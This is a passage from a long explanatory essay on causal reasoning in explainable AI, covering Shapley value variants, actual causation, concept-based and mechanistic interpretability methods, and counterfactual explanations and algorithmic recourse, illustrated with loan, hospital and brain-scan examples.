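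When several genes are correlated, the Lasso may keep one and drop the others, and the one it keeps may not be the cause. Suppose x₂ is the cause, but the Lasso has kept x₁, a correlated gene. The interventional version gives x₂ no credit, so a researcher relying on it would never test x₂. The observational version gives x₂ 40% of the credit, which may be enough for her to test it.

But the observational version would give x₂ the same 40% if x₁ were the cause and x₂ were only correlated with it. Spreading the credit makes a true cause more likely to get some, but it doesn't show which gene is the cause. That is useful for deciding what to test in a laboratory, where missing a gene is worse than running a few wasted tests, but it would be a poor basis for choosing a treatment. Observational values can also credit suppressor variables, so they don't always reflect associations with the target.

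Chen and colleagues also found that changing the model can bring a similar benefit. The elastic net, a relative of the Lasso, tends to spread weight across correlated features. In the income example, it might produce x₁ + x₂ instead of 2x₁, and the interventional values would then be −1 and −1. On the leukemia data, the interventional ranking found more of the causal genes with an elastic net than with the Lasso. This was about as good as using the Lasso with observational values. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the main calculation for the observational values took six hours on a laptop.

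An explanation that is true to the model can also help people learn about the data if they choose a model that keeps correlated features. This works for a scientist who can train whatever model she likes, but a loan applicant has to ask about the model the lender actually used.

Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, dispute the slogan for a different reason. Observational values average the outputs of f, so they reflect both the model and the data. In a model of a court's decisions, f predicts reoffending from a person's record, which is correlated with race. Michiels and colleagues want the explanation to give race no credit, since f doesn't use it. In a hospital, a model of the same form predicts heart attacks from a high heart rate and doesn't use obesity. Here they want the explanation to give obesity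 some credit, because losing weight could lower the patient's heart rate and so the predicted risk.

An observational Shapley value can be split into an interventional part and a part that comes from the dependence between features. In the income example, the interventional part is −1.2 for income (x₁) and 0 for x₂, and the dependence part is 0 for income and −0.8 for x₂. A user can see from the split that the model doesn't use x₂, which gets its credit only through its correlation with other features. However, the interventional part for income is −1.2, while its interventional Shapley value is −2, so the −1.2 doesn't measure the effect of changing the income entry from the average.

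In the hospital example, the split's reliance on associations is also a serious limitation for a patient deciding what to do. Losing weight is good advice only if obesity affects heart rate, but the dependence part would be the same if obesity and heart rate merely had a common cause. Michiels and colleagues agree that causal relations would be more intuitive, but use associations because causal knowledge is often unavailable.

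### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers haven't settled on one version. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) uses the interventional version and writes it with a do() to make clear that it sets features rather than conditioning on them. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) says that the off-manifold version is widely used, but describes it as a simplification of the on-manifold version, obtained by assuming that features are independent. Janzing and colleagues had rejected that description seven years earlier. People who use the same formula may therefore still disagree about whether it is the quantity they want or an approximation of it.

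More of the new work tries to add knowledge of how the features are related. *RelShap* (2026) considers cases where one feature determines another, as when a lender records income and also an income band calculated from it. In its linear example, the method fills in the band whenever income is known, but doesn't infer income from the band. Under the formulas, half of the credit that the interventional version gives to the band moves to income. Causal Shapley values would do the same, since changing someone's income changes their band. The causal knowledge is easy to get here because the lender wrote the rule that turns income into a band.

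*Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to learn the causal relations between features from data, and *cc-Shapley* argues that measuring the importance of several features together requires causal context. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* reviews methods that credit the arrows in a causal diagram as well as the features. Such a method could report that an applicant's schooling lowered her score through its effect on income, which is more informative than a single number for schooling.

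Auditors have begun to use Shapley values as data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a test of whether a model treats groups equally. The auditor computes Shapley values for many people and trains a second model to predict each person's group from those values alone. If the second model does better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the first model treats the groups differently. The test can find differences that average scores conceal, for example if women lose points for one feature and gain as many for another.

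The test is demanding, though. A lender whose model used only income would fail it wherever men earned more than women, since a large negative score for income would suggest that the applicant was a woman. Ferrara intends the test to catch proxies, so this result isn't an error by that standard. But the lender would still need to find out whether the model was using income as a stand-in for sex or because income affects repayment, and the Shapley values don't show which.

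Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that the choice of v(S) often matters most. They propose a ten-item checklist for researchers to report alongside their scores. A lender could similarly name the version of v(S) it used in a letter to an applicant. Otherwise, she can't tell whether "Schooling: −0.8" means that people with her schooling tend to have lower incomes, or that more schooling would have raised her income and so her score. She may also wrongly assume that the model used her schooling.

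## Causal explanations of a model's behaviour

A loan applicant can find out whether the lender's model used her schooling by changing only that entry on her form, if the lender will run the model again. A model usually returns the same output for the same input, so two runs show what it did and what it would have done with the other entry. Nobody can rerun her life with more schooling to see whether it would have helped her repay, so a researcher would have to experiment on many other people instead.

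Confounding is also less of a problem. Sani and colleagues note that a prediction depends only on the input, so the complete input and the prediction have no hidden common cause. The model gives an application the same score whether a real person sent it or an engineer made it up. Confounding can still affect a single entry. For example, card holders get higher scores from the card-and-job model because of their jobs. But an engineer can change the card entry and leave the job entry alone, which is hard to do with people.

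Users of Google's image-labelling service once ran an experiment of this kind. The service had labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand a "gun" and one in a light-skinned hand an "electronic device". The two photos differed in other ways too, so someone crudely recolored the dark hand in the first photo, and the label changed to "monocular". The edit shows that the color of those pixels affected the label, which comparing the two photos could not show. (Google revised the system but denied that there was evidence of systemic bias.)

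### Redundant causes

Reruns are harder to interpret when an output has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a secure job (x₁ = 1) or a guarantor (x₂ = 1), so that f = x₁ OR x₂, and an applicant has both.

| Secure job | Guarantor | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Approve (her actual application) |
| 0 | 1 | Approve |
| 1 | 0 | Approve |
| 0 | 0 | Refuse |

The but-for test, which courts also use, counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. By this test, nothing on the form caused the approval, not even her job or her guarantor. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) argues that counterfactual explanations in general rely on this test and so miss overdetermination, where several sufficient causes are present, and preemption, where one cause acts before another can.

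Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of "actual cause" to deal with such cases. It concerns the causes of one particular event, not general claims like "smoking causes cancer". Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares three versions, all of which have roughly this form. A set of facts caused an outcome if:

1. The facts and the outcome both occurred.
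2. With certain other variables held fixed, changing the facts would have changed the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

The versions differ mainly in which values the other variables may be held at. The original version allows, within limits, values that they didn't actually have. One can therefore set the guarantor entry to 0. The job entry then decides the outcome, so it is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the guarantor entry. The 2015 version allows only the variables' actual values, so the guarantor entry can't be set to 0 to test the job entry, and changing the job entry alone makes no difference. Changing both entries leads to a refusal, so the pair is the cause and each entry is only part of it.

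A second lender requires both a job and a guarantor. Losing either one would lead to a refusal, so all the versions count each as a cause. Only the 2015 version gives different answers for the two lenders. Halpern considers this an advantage but admits he knows no convincing way to argue that a definition of cause is the right one.

In his example of preemption, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken it instead, so her throw fails the but-for test. But Billy's rock didn't actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. No fact we could hold fixed would make Billy's throw a cause.

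Software can work the same way. Suppose the lender's program checks the job first, approves the applicant at once if the job is secure, and looks for a guarantor only if it isn't. If an applicant has both, the guarantor check doesn't approve her, because the program has already done so. If we hold fixed that the guarantor check doesn't approve her and take away her job, the program refuses her, so the job caused her approval and the guarantor did not. A program that reads both entries together would give the same output for every application, so someone has to read the code to tell the two programs apart, however many times they are rerun.

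*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) describes a responsibility score that measures how much each cause contributed. The score is usually 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the cause makes a difference. The applicant's job and guarantor each score ½. If her savings would also have been enough, each of the three would score ⅓. Computing these scores is intractable in general, even with yes-or-no features, and *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) reports that methods for finding actual causes are still scarce.

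### What Beckers adds

Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, places actual causes between counterfactual explanations and sufficient explanations, which are sets of values that guarantee the output. An actual cause is roughly part of a minimal set of this kind, where some other value in its place would not also have guaranteed the output. So the applicant's job and her guarantor are both causes of her approval, because having either one guarantees approval and lacking it does not. Halpern and Pearl's original definition gives the same result, but the 2015 version does not.

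He gives a numerical example in which a lender approves an application if

income + 5 × savings > 225,000

A loan applicant earns 250,000 and has savings of 125,000, made up of an initial deposit of 50,000 and 30% of her income. If she had earned 200,000, she would have had savings of 110,000 and still got the loan. Her deposit alone would have been enough. But only the higher income guarantees approval even if she spends all her savings, so Beckers counts her earning 250,000 rather than 200,000 as a cause of the approval. Knowing this would be useful to her if she were thinking of taking a lower-paid job and spending her savings.

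Comparing a variable's actual value with other values rules out some conditions that guarantee an outcome without causing it. Suppose a fire sets off the sprinklers, which put it out, and the building survives. As long as the sprinklers work, the fire guarantees that the building survives. But the absence of a fire would guarantee this even if the sprinklers were broken, so the fire isn't an actual cause of the survival.

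Beckers proves that if the inputs don't affect each other, as when someone edits entries on a form, the actual causes are the members of minimal guarantees, the abductive explanations described earlier. John Jones's birth control pills and his being male have equal standing as causes of the model's prediction "not pregnant". The pills seemed irrelevant because removing them changed nothing, but changing "male" would have changed nothing either.

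Beckers thinks that feature attributions, which he calls "purely associational", are appropriate for explaining a model itself. He wants actual causes for advice about acting in the world. However, the lender that accepts a job or a guarantor shows that actual causes matter for explaining the model as well. A tool that changed one entry at a time would give both entries a score of zero. (SHAP changes entries in combination, so it would normally give both some credit.)

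Redundancy can also hide discrimination. In another of his examples, a company hires an applicant only if neither Billy nor Cindy rejects her. Billy rejects everyone who is religious and Cindy rejects everyone who isn't. A religious applicant would also have been rejected without her religion, so the decision passes a but-for test of fairness. But Cindy did not reject her, and if we hold that fixed, she would have got the job had she not been religious, so her religion caused the rejection. If Billy and Cindy were two filters inside a black box, an auditor who could only edit applications would see only that every application is rejected, and could not discover why.

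### From pixels to concepts

An image classifier's inputs are pixels, which are harder for people to interpret than the entries in a loan application. Changing one pixel of an X-ray will rarely change the diagnosis, and a doctor could do little with a list of a thousand pixels that together would change it. The same pixels can also show more than one concept, so if a tool highlights a bird's wing, a user can't tell whether the wing's shape or its pattern affected the classification.

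People would rather have explanations in terms of concepts such as "fluid in the lung", but there is no entry for fluid to change. One has to produce an image with fluid and another without it. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) defines the effect of a yes-or-no concept C on a classifier f as

E_g[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E_g[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

where I is an image and g is the process that generates it. The result depends on g. Suppose a network detects fluid only by the blurred lower edge of the lung. A generator that blurred this edge whenever it added fluid would reveal a large effect. A generator that painted a pale patch and left the edge sharp would reveal none, although its user would also believe that she had added fluid.

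The same difficulty arises with text. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses a structural causal model of how a text comes about, changes one concept, lets the change affect whatever depends on it, and has a language model write the new text. It compares the measured effects of these changes on five models with the effects that explanation methods report, and finds that the methods could be much better. It also finds that proprietary language models react less to demographic concepts, probably because their developers added training to reduce bias.

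Like a causal Shapley value, an effect measured in this way includes a feature's indirect influence through other features. If the causal model of a job application made gender affect work experience, changing the applicant's gender would also change her work experience.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses concept effects to check language models' explanations of their own answers. The researchers remove or replace concepts in a question and estimate how much this changes the answer. They then compare this estimate with the effect the model's explanation implies. If changing a patient's sex changed the answer to a medical question, an explanation that mentioned only the symptoms would leave out a cause.

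### Learning causes from annotated images

The method of Sani and colleagues avoids the need to generate new images. It has three steps:

1. Train a network on the pixels in the usual way and record its prediction, Ŷ, for each image.
2. Make a table with one row per image, containing Ŷ and the concepts that people have marked as present or absent. Give this table to an algorithm called Fast Causal Inference, or FCI, with the instruction that Ŷ can't cause any of the concepts.
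3. Read off the links between the concepts and Ŷ in the graph that FCI returns.

FCI begins by linking every pair of variables. It removes a link if the two variables turn out to be independent, either overall or among cases that agree on some of the other variables. It then works out what it can about the direction of the remaining links. For a concept Z, the possible results are:

| Link | Meaning |
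|---|---|
| Z → Ŷ | Z is a cause of the prediction |
| Z ↔ Ŷ | Z is not a cause, but it shares an unmeasured cause with the prediction |
| Z ∘→ Ŷ | Z is a cause, or shares an unmeasured cause with the prediction, or both |
| No link | Z and the prediction are independent, at least once one takes some other concepts into account |

A simulation shows how FCI can detect that something is missing from the table. Each image may contain a vertical bar, a horizontal bar, a circle and a rectangle. A simulated person responds to 38% of images with neither a vertical bar nor a circle, 78% of those with only a circle, 88% of those with only a vertical bar, and 98% of those with both. Horizontal bars and rectangles don't affect the response. But circles and horizontal bars make rectangles more likely, and horizontal bars tend to appear in images without vertical bars.

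The researchers trained a network on 5,000 of these images, and it predicted the response correctly for 81% of 2,000 new ones. Under their equations, no model could do better. The best rule is to predict a response if there is a vertical bar or a circle, so the network had probably learned another version of x₁ OR x₂. That rule predicts a response for 83% of images without a horizontal bar and 67% of images with one, although the bar makes no difference to the prediction. (Sani and colleagues describe the horizontal bar as independent of the response, which their equations contradict.)

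They then left the circle out of the table. From what remained, one can reason as follows:

1. Among images that agree on the vertical bar, the horizontal bar carries no information about the prediction.
2. Horizontal bars and rectangles go together. If rectangles affected the prediction, horizontal bars would therefore carry some information about it, even among those images. So rectangles don't affect the prediction.
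3. Rectangles are still associated with the prediction, and a prediction can't put a rectangle into an image. So the two must share a cause that isn't in the table.

FCI therefore linked the rectangle to the prediction with ↔ and marked the vertical bar as a possible cause. The missing cause was the circle, but the evidence for it is weak. Under the best rule, the network predicts a response for 76% of images with a rectangle and 73% of those without, a difference that a smaller sample could easily have missed.

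The method also assumes faithfulness, which again rules out effects that happen to cancel out. It assumes that the concepts and predictions don't form causal loops, and that a simpler function of concepts, some of which may be missing from the table, can approximate what the network does. Sani and colleagues call the graph an intentionally coarse approximation, because the network computes its output from pixels. An arrow from "fluid" to Ŷ must therefore refer to the fluid visible in the X-ray, since changing the label in the table wouldn't change the network's output.

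The method was tested on real images of birds and lungs. The bird network sorted photos into nine groups and classified 87% of the test photos correctly. The bird data recorded 26 features for each of 3,538 photos. Across 50 resampled versions of the data, FCI most consistently identified wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape as causes or possible causes of the network's prediction.

The X-ray network was about 75% accurate at distinguishing 120 images of pneumonia from 119 images of people without it. Of seven findings taken from radiologists' reports, FCI most consistently selected fluid around the lung, partial collapse of the lung, and infiltration (abnormal material in the lung tissue). The researchers found this reassuring because doctors associate these findings with pneumonia. But the researchers had chosen comparison images whose reports listed no findings, so a network that only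 distinguished abnormal lungs from normal ones could have produced a similar graph.

LIME and SHAP, applied to the same networks, highlighted much of the bird's body or large parts of the lungs. Sani and colleagues concluded that these highlights were largely uninformative for their purposes, because they didn't separate wing shape from wing pattern or show what mattered across all the images. The comparison doesn't show that a causal method beats an associational one, because FCI used a table of concepts that people had prepared, while LIME and SHAP used only pixels. A table of correlations between the same concepts and Ŷ would also have separated wing shape from wing pattern. The simulation gives a better reason to use FCI, because correlations would have made the horizontal bar look important.

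Nobody knows the true causes of the real networks' predictions, so the researchers could only judge whether the results looked plausible. They suggest testing the results by altering X-rays realistically, for example by adding fluid. Their method is most useful to an auditor who has a company's predictions but can't run its model. But if the data can't rule out hidden common causes, the method may return only "possible causes".

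### Inside the network

Someone with full access can also look at activations, the values that a network's internal nodes take while it processes an input. They can study these with a probe, a simple model trained to predict a fact about the input from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about that fact. This association doesn't show that the network uses the information.

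Suppose, for example, that an internal node of the card-only model is 1 for card holders and 0 for everyone else. A probe that guesses "secure job" whenever the node is 1 will be correct for 800 of the lender's 1,000 borrowers, although the model never received any job information. Even a perfect probe may find information that the network doesn't use. If another network copied the job entry to a node that no later layer uses, a probe could recover every applicant's job from that node, but overwriting it would not change any score.

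Overwriting a node and watching the output is an experiment, so it can show that the node has an effect. But it can miss an effect if two nodes carry the same information and either is enough, because changing only one of them doesn't change the output, as with the job and the guarantor. The new value may also be one that the node never takes on real inputs, and then the result may reveal little about how the network normally behaves.

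Karimi describes mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' inner workings, as exact causal discovery on a model's computation graph. But a graph of billions of nodes is too large for anyone to understand. Researchers can use causal abstraction to test whether a short algorithm that people can understand describes what the network does.

For example, suppose a network takes an applicant's pay, her partner's pay and their rent, in thousands a month, and returns what is left after rent. A researcher thinks that it first adds the two pays to get a household income and then subtracts the rent. A colleague thinks that it first subtracts the rent from the applicant's own pay and then adds the partner's. Both algorithms give the right answer for everyone, so ordinary runs can't decide between them. The researcher can test her idea with an interchange intervention:

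1. Run the network for Ann, whose pay is 2, partner's pay 1 and rent 1. The output is 2.
2. Run it for Beth, whose pay is 5, partner's pay 2 and rent 3. The output is 4.
3. Run it for Ann again, but replace the activations that supposedly hold her household income with those from Beth's run.

If those activations hold household income, the output should be Beth's household income minus Ann's rent, or 7 − 1 = 6. If they hold the applicant's pay minus rent instead, the output should be Beth's pay minus her rent, plus Ann's partner's pay, or 2 + 1 = 3. The network's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which it gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

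More than one explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose the network has three internal nodes that copy the three entries, and a last step that adds the first two and subtracts the third. The researcher can treat the sum of the first two nodes as household income. To give Ann Beth's household income, she raises Ann's first two nodes from 2 and 1 to 4 and 3, and the output is 4 + 3 − 1 = 6, as she predicted. Her colleague can treat the first node minus the third as pay after rent. To raise it from 1 to 2, he changes the first and third nodes from 2 and 1 to 2.5 and 0.5, and the output is 2.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 3, as he predicted. Both algorithms pass every test of this kind, although no single node stores household income or pay after rent.

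*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found the same problem in trained networks, in a setting where researchers could list all the competing explanations. Several circuits (parts of a network) reproduced the network's behavior without error, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Several algorithms also reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and a single algorithm could match several parts of the activations equally well.

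The test can even succeed on a network that has learned nothing. To apply it, a researcher needs a map from activations to the algorithm's variables, like the sum of two nodes in the example. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) allowed complicated, non-linear maps and reached an accuracy of over 80% on untrained networks with random weights. Presumably the map, rather than the network, did most of the computation. Allowing only linear maps avoids this problem but may miss information that a network stores non-linearly. So a high score means little unless the researcher also reports which maps she allowed.

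A true but incomplete explanation can also fail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that causal abstraction is all or nothing, so an algorithm that is right about most swaps but not all of them does not count as an abstraction. That makes it hard to say how far an explanation holds for new inputs, or for another network trained on the same task.

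These results mainly cast doubt on claims about which algorithm a network "really" runs. Changing those two nodes raises Ann's output to 6, whichever algorithm the researcher has in mind. An engineer who wants to know what a particular edit will do can rely on that result, at least for inputs like the ones she has tested.

### The eyeball and the tumor

Blake, Chockler and colleagues (2023), in *MRxaI*, studied a network that looks for tumors in brain scans. The scans came from 110 patients with low-grade glioma, a type of brain cancer, and the network was about 91% accurate. A radiologist had outlined the tumor in each image that contained one. One of the tools that the researchers used to explain the network was ReX, which applies Halpern and Pearl's ideas to images:

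1. ReX divides the image into a few areas and makes many copies with different areas masked.
2. It runs the network on each copy. If the visible areas are enough to get the original verdict, they count as a cause, and ReX gives each area a degree of responsibility that depends on how many areas were needed.
3. It divides the most responsible areas into smaller ones and repeats the process.
4. It collects pixels, starting with the most responsible, until they are enough by themselves to produce the verdict.

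ReX highlighted the tumor in some scans and an eyeball in others. *Causality in Explainable AI*, a blog post from CHAI, a British research hub on healthcare AI, shows an eyeball highlighted in a scan that the network had correctly classified as cancerous. Blake and colleagues suggest that the network confuses eyeballs with tumors because eyeballs have sharp edges, as tumors often do.

CHAI concludes that the network used the eyeball rather than the tumor. ReX's result doesn't quite establish this, because it shows only that the eyeball was sufficient. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) points out that Halpern's definition of explanation includes clauses about both necessity and sufficiency. If the tumor would also have been enough, the scan is another case of x₁ OR x₂. Masking only the eyeball would help to test this, because a changed verdict would show that the tumor wasn't enough to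 produce the original one.

The network may also have predicted cancer too often. When another tool, RISE, masked about 10% of the image at a time, the network still classified 77% of the masked copies as "tumor". Many areas may therefore be sufficient for that classification, and a tool that reports only one can make that area look more important than it is.

Blake and colleagues ranked the tools by how closely the highlighted area matched the radiologist's outline. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, ReX averaged 0.42, Grad-CAM (a tool that needs access to the network's internals) 0.33, SHAP 0.27, LIME 0.16 and RISE 0.10. But a tool scores well on this measure by finding the tumor, whether or not the network used it. If the network's verdict depended on the eyeball, a tool that correctly highlighted the eyeball would score 0.

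"The eyeball caused the network's output" can be a true causal explanation, but the eyeball did not cause the patient's tumor and isn't a sign of it. The explanation is useful to engineers, who can digitally remove eyes and skulls from the scans before they train the next network. It also gives a doctor a reason to distrust the network's output, even though the patient does have a tumor.

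## Counterfactual explanations and advice on what to change

A refused loan applicant can't use an explanation to retrain the lender's model, as an engineer could, so she is more likely to ask what would have to be different about her. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed answering with a sentence such as "You were denied a loan because your annual income was £30,000", then telling her that an income of £45,000 would have got her the loan. The lender can write this without disclosing the model's internals.

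In their definition, a counterfactual explanation gives new values for certain variables, ideally as close as possible to the old ones, and keeps everything else the same.

### The nearest input with another output

To find the new values, one keeps the model f fixed and searches over possible inputs:

arg min_x′ max_λ  λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's actual input, x′ is a candidate replacement, and y′ is the output she wants. The first term penalises candidates whose output differs from y′, and d(x, x′) penalises candidates that are far from x. In practice, the search repeats with increasing values of λ, which give the first term more weight, until the output is close enough to y′.

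Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance by

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between people's values for feature k and the median value. Dividing by it means that £1,000 counts for less in a feature that varies widely. This distance also tends to favor inputs that change only a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

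The choice of distance affects which changes a counterfactual explanation shows people. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their score on the LSAT entrance exam. For each student, they looked for the nearest input that would have made the prediction average. One student had a grade average of 3.1, an LSAT score of 39 and a prediction slightly above average. With ordinary squared distance and race restricted to its two recorded values, the nearest such input had a grade average of 1.5 and an LSAT score of 38.4. With the distance above, the grade average stayed at 3.1 and the LSAT score fell to 34.

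For the two Black students in their examples, the nearest inputs had higher LSAT scores and also gave the student's race as white, which showed that the network used race. Explanations of the same network's predictions for the three white students left race unchanged. So an explanation that doesn't mention race is not evidence that the model ignores it. A lender could also choose a distance measure that treats a change of race as very large, so that its explanations would almost never mention race.

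An applicant could take the sentence about the £45,000 income to mean any of these:

- If her form had said £45,000 and all the other entries had been the same, the model would have approved it.
- If she raises her income to £45,000, the model will approve her.
- If she raises her income to £45,000, she will be more likely to repay.

The search supports only the claim about the form. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes "naive assumptions that variables are independent". They defend this partly by pointing out that people can use the explanations to check their data for errors. If a clerk typed the wrong income, correcting it won't alter the other entries. They also think lenders would find it extremely hard to build an accurate causal model and explain it to the public. But one of their three aims is to help people get a better decision in future, and for that an applicant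 needs to know what would happen if her income really rose.

### From another form to a real action

Recourse means the actions a person can take to get a better decision. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) use a scoring rule, which Beckers also uses, to show how recourse differs from the nearest input. A lender adds an applicant's salary to five times her savings and approves her if the total reaches 225,000. She earns $75,000 and has $25,000 saved, so her score is 200,000. People in this example save 30% of any rise in salary.

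| | Salary | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 75,000 | 25,000 | 200,000 |
| Only the salary entry changes | 100,000 | 25,000 | 225,000 |
| Only the savings entry changes | 75,000 | 30,000 | 225,000 |
| She gets a raise to 85,000 | 85,000 | 28,000 | 225,000 |
| She gets a raise to 100,000 | 100,000 | 32,500 | 262,500 |

A counterfactual explanation would tell her that she needed a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. In fact a salary of $85,000 is enough. One can work this out from the causal model in three steps:

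1. Her savings are $2,500 more than 30% of her salary. Treat this $2,500 as a fact about her that a raise wouldn't change.
2. Set her salary to $85,000.
3. Her savings become 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000, and her score becomes 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

Each extra dollar of salary adds 1 point to her score directly and 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 points through her savings. She is 25,000 points short, so she needs a raise of 25,000 / 2.5 = $10,000. If she took the explanation as advice, she would look for a raise of $25,000, two and a half times as large as necessary. She would match the input the explanation describes only if she saved none of that raise.

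Karimi and colleagues prove that changing the features listed in a counterfactual explanation is generally guaranteed to produce the input it describes only if those features don't affect any others. The advice about savings meets this condition, because saving more doesn't raise her salary.

In other cases, a person could follow the advice without improving the prediction. In their second example, a team is choosing where to plant rice, and fields are about one degree cooler for every 100 metres of altitude. Suppose a model of the harvest adds one point for each 100 metres of altitude and one point for each degree of warmth, and the team needs three more points. A counterfactual explanation could recommend a field 300 metres higher, but that field would also be three degrees cooler, so the prediction would stay the same.

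Someone who gives advice also has to decide what counts as an action. A person can't change her race, and can only get older. She can't set her own credit score, but it may rise if her salary or savings do. One action can also change several entries at once. For example, moving to a better-paid job raises her salary but resets her length of employment to zero.

The easiest action is hard to identify even when the causal model is right. Karimi and colleagues calculate that the $10,000 raise is about half as difficult as the extra $5,000 of savings by dividing each change by the range of that feature in the data. An applicant whose parents would give her $5,000 could reasonably find the savings easier. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering people several counterfactual explanations, and offering several actions seems sensible too.

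Karimi and colleagues also tested their approach on German credit records. The model had rated a 32-year-old man as a risky customer for a loan of $1,938 over 24 months. The older method's advice amounted to waiting six years, while theirs was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which they scored as 42% less effort. Across 50 people with unfavorable predictions, the older method's suggestions required on average 39% more effort than theirs for a logistic regression and 65% more for a decision tree.

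The direction of that result isn't informative, because Karimi and colleagues prove that, given the causal model, their method never recommends an action that takes more effort than following a counterfactual explanation that works. The size of the difference depends on a causal diagram they assumed and on equations they fitted to the records by linear regression, and nobody tried out the advice.

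Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that recourse cannot be guaranteed without the true equations. If the applicant saves only 10% of her raise, for example, a salary of $85,000 brings her savings to $26,000 and her score to 215,000, and the lender refuses her again. Karimi and colleagues suggest looking instead for actions that work with high probability. If the share she would save is equally likely to be anywhere between 10% and 50%, a salary of $85,000 would be enough half the time, and about $90,600 would be enough 95% of the time.

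Recourse also takes time. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning*, a 2020 review, notes that such advice assumes the classifier will be the same when the person reapplies. In its example, a bank tells Alice to earn $10,000 more, get a master's degree, or do some of both. The bank may well have retrained its model by the time she graduates. She will also be older, and age is one of the model's inputs.

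### Advice that changes only the prediction

Following advice can reliably raise a person's score without changing the outcome the score is meant to predict. This was true of the premium card in the first section, because a confounder linked the card to repayment. It also happens when a feature is an effect of the target, like the behaviour in the earlier example of a genetic condition.

Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have an infection. Of these, 90 have a fever, and so do 90 of the other 900 patients. A model uses only temperature to estimate the risk of infection, and its estimate is 50% for patients with a fever and 1.2% for the rest. A patient with a fever would have got an estimate of 1.2% if her temperature had been normal, and she could get that estimate by taking a drug that lowers her temperature before the nurse measures it. But the drug doesn't change whether she is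 infected, so her chance of being infected is still 50%.

If all 180 feverish patients took the drug, the model would predict about 12 infections among the 1,000 patients, but 100 would still be infected. If the hospital then retrained the model on these records, temperature would no longer help predict infection. The new model would estimate a 10% risk for everyone, and taking the drug would no longer lower a patient's estimate.

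In *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021) argue that recourse that changes only the prediction doesn't improve the person's situation and may fail once someone refits the model. They would recommend only actions that improve both the prediction and the target. They also offer a simpler rule that has the same result under certain assumptions: recommend interventions only on causes of the target. In the hospital example, this rule excludes the fever drug and allows an antibiotic.

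*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) makes improving the target the main aim. One of its examples is a hiring model that favors CVs with certain keywords. The keywords may be associated with being qualified, but adding them to a CV doesn't make anyone better at the job.

A lender may still refuse people who have improved their chance of repaying. If a borrower without a card finds a secure job, her chance of repaying rises from 50% to 90%, but her score under the card-only model stays at 58% unless she also gets the card. The ICR paper therefore also shows how to design a predictor for people who have followed the advice, so that improvement leads to acceptance.

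Advice that changes only predictions can also hurt the lender. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) argues that when people follow such advice, the model becomes less accurate, the lender has to redesign it, and the old advice often stops working. The paper proposes designing the model and the advice together. It reports theoretical and experimental evidence that causal recourse substantially reduces the incentive to game the model and makes predictions more accurate.

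An applicant who wants a loan might still prefer the advice that only changes her score. At the card-only lender, the card would raise her score by 24 points, and she would not learn this from advice limited to causes of repayment. But she may be worse off with a loan she can't repay. König and colleagues' distinction between auditing a model and advising a person helps here. An auditor needs to know about the card because it reveals a weakness in the model. The lender could tell the applicant about the card too, provided it also told her that having it wouldn't make her any more likely to repay.

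### Whether a counterfactual explains the refusal

*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) separates the question of why a bank refused an applicant a loan from the question of what she can do to get the loan in future. A counterfactual explanation could be a good answer to the first question even if it is poor advice.

Baron disputes this in an article for The Conversation. He imagines that a bank's system gives an applicant named Sara a low credit score. The bank runs the system on altered versions of her data and finds that the smallest change that would get her the loan is a higher income. It tells her that her income was too low. Baron's argument against this explanation goes roughly as follows:

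1. Changing a system's inputs and observing its outputs gives information about correlations.
2. A correlation is not enough to establish a cause.
3. Explaining why an event occurred requires knowing what caused it.
4. So the bank can say with confidence only that income and credit score are correlated, and Sara still has no explanation.

Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a review of existing algorithms. They say that the algorithms that don't look inside the model lack a basis in causal theory, and that the major ones produce spurious correlations rather than causal relationships.

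The weak point in Baron's argument is the claim about correlations. The bank changed only Sara's income entry and got a different result, rather than just comparing her with richer customers. On Woodward's theory, that makes the entry a cause of the output. Baron himself accepts, in the journal paper discussed earlier, that counterfactual explanations can identify causes of a model's output.

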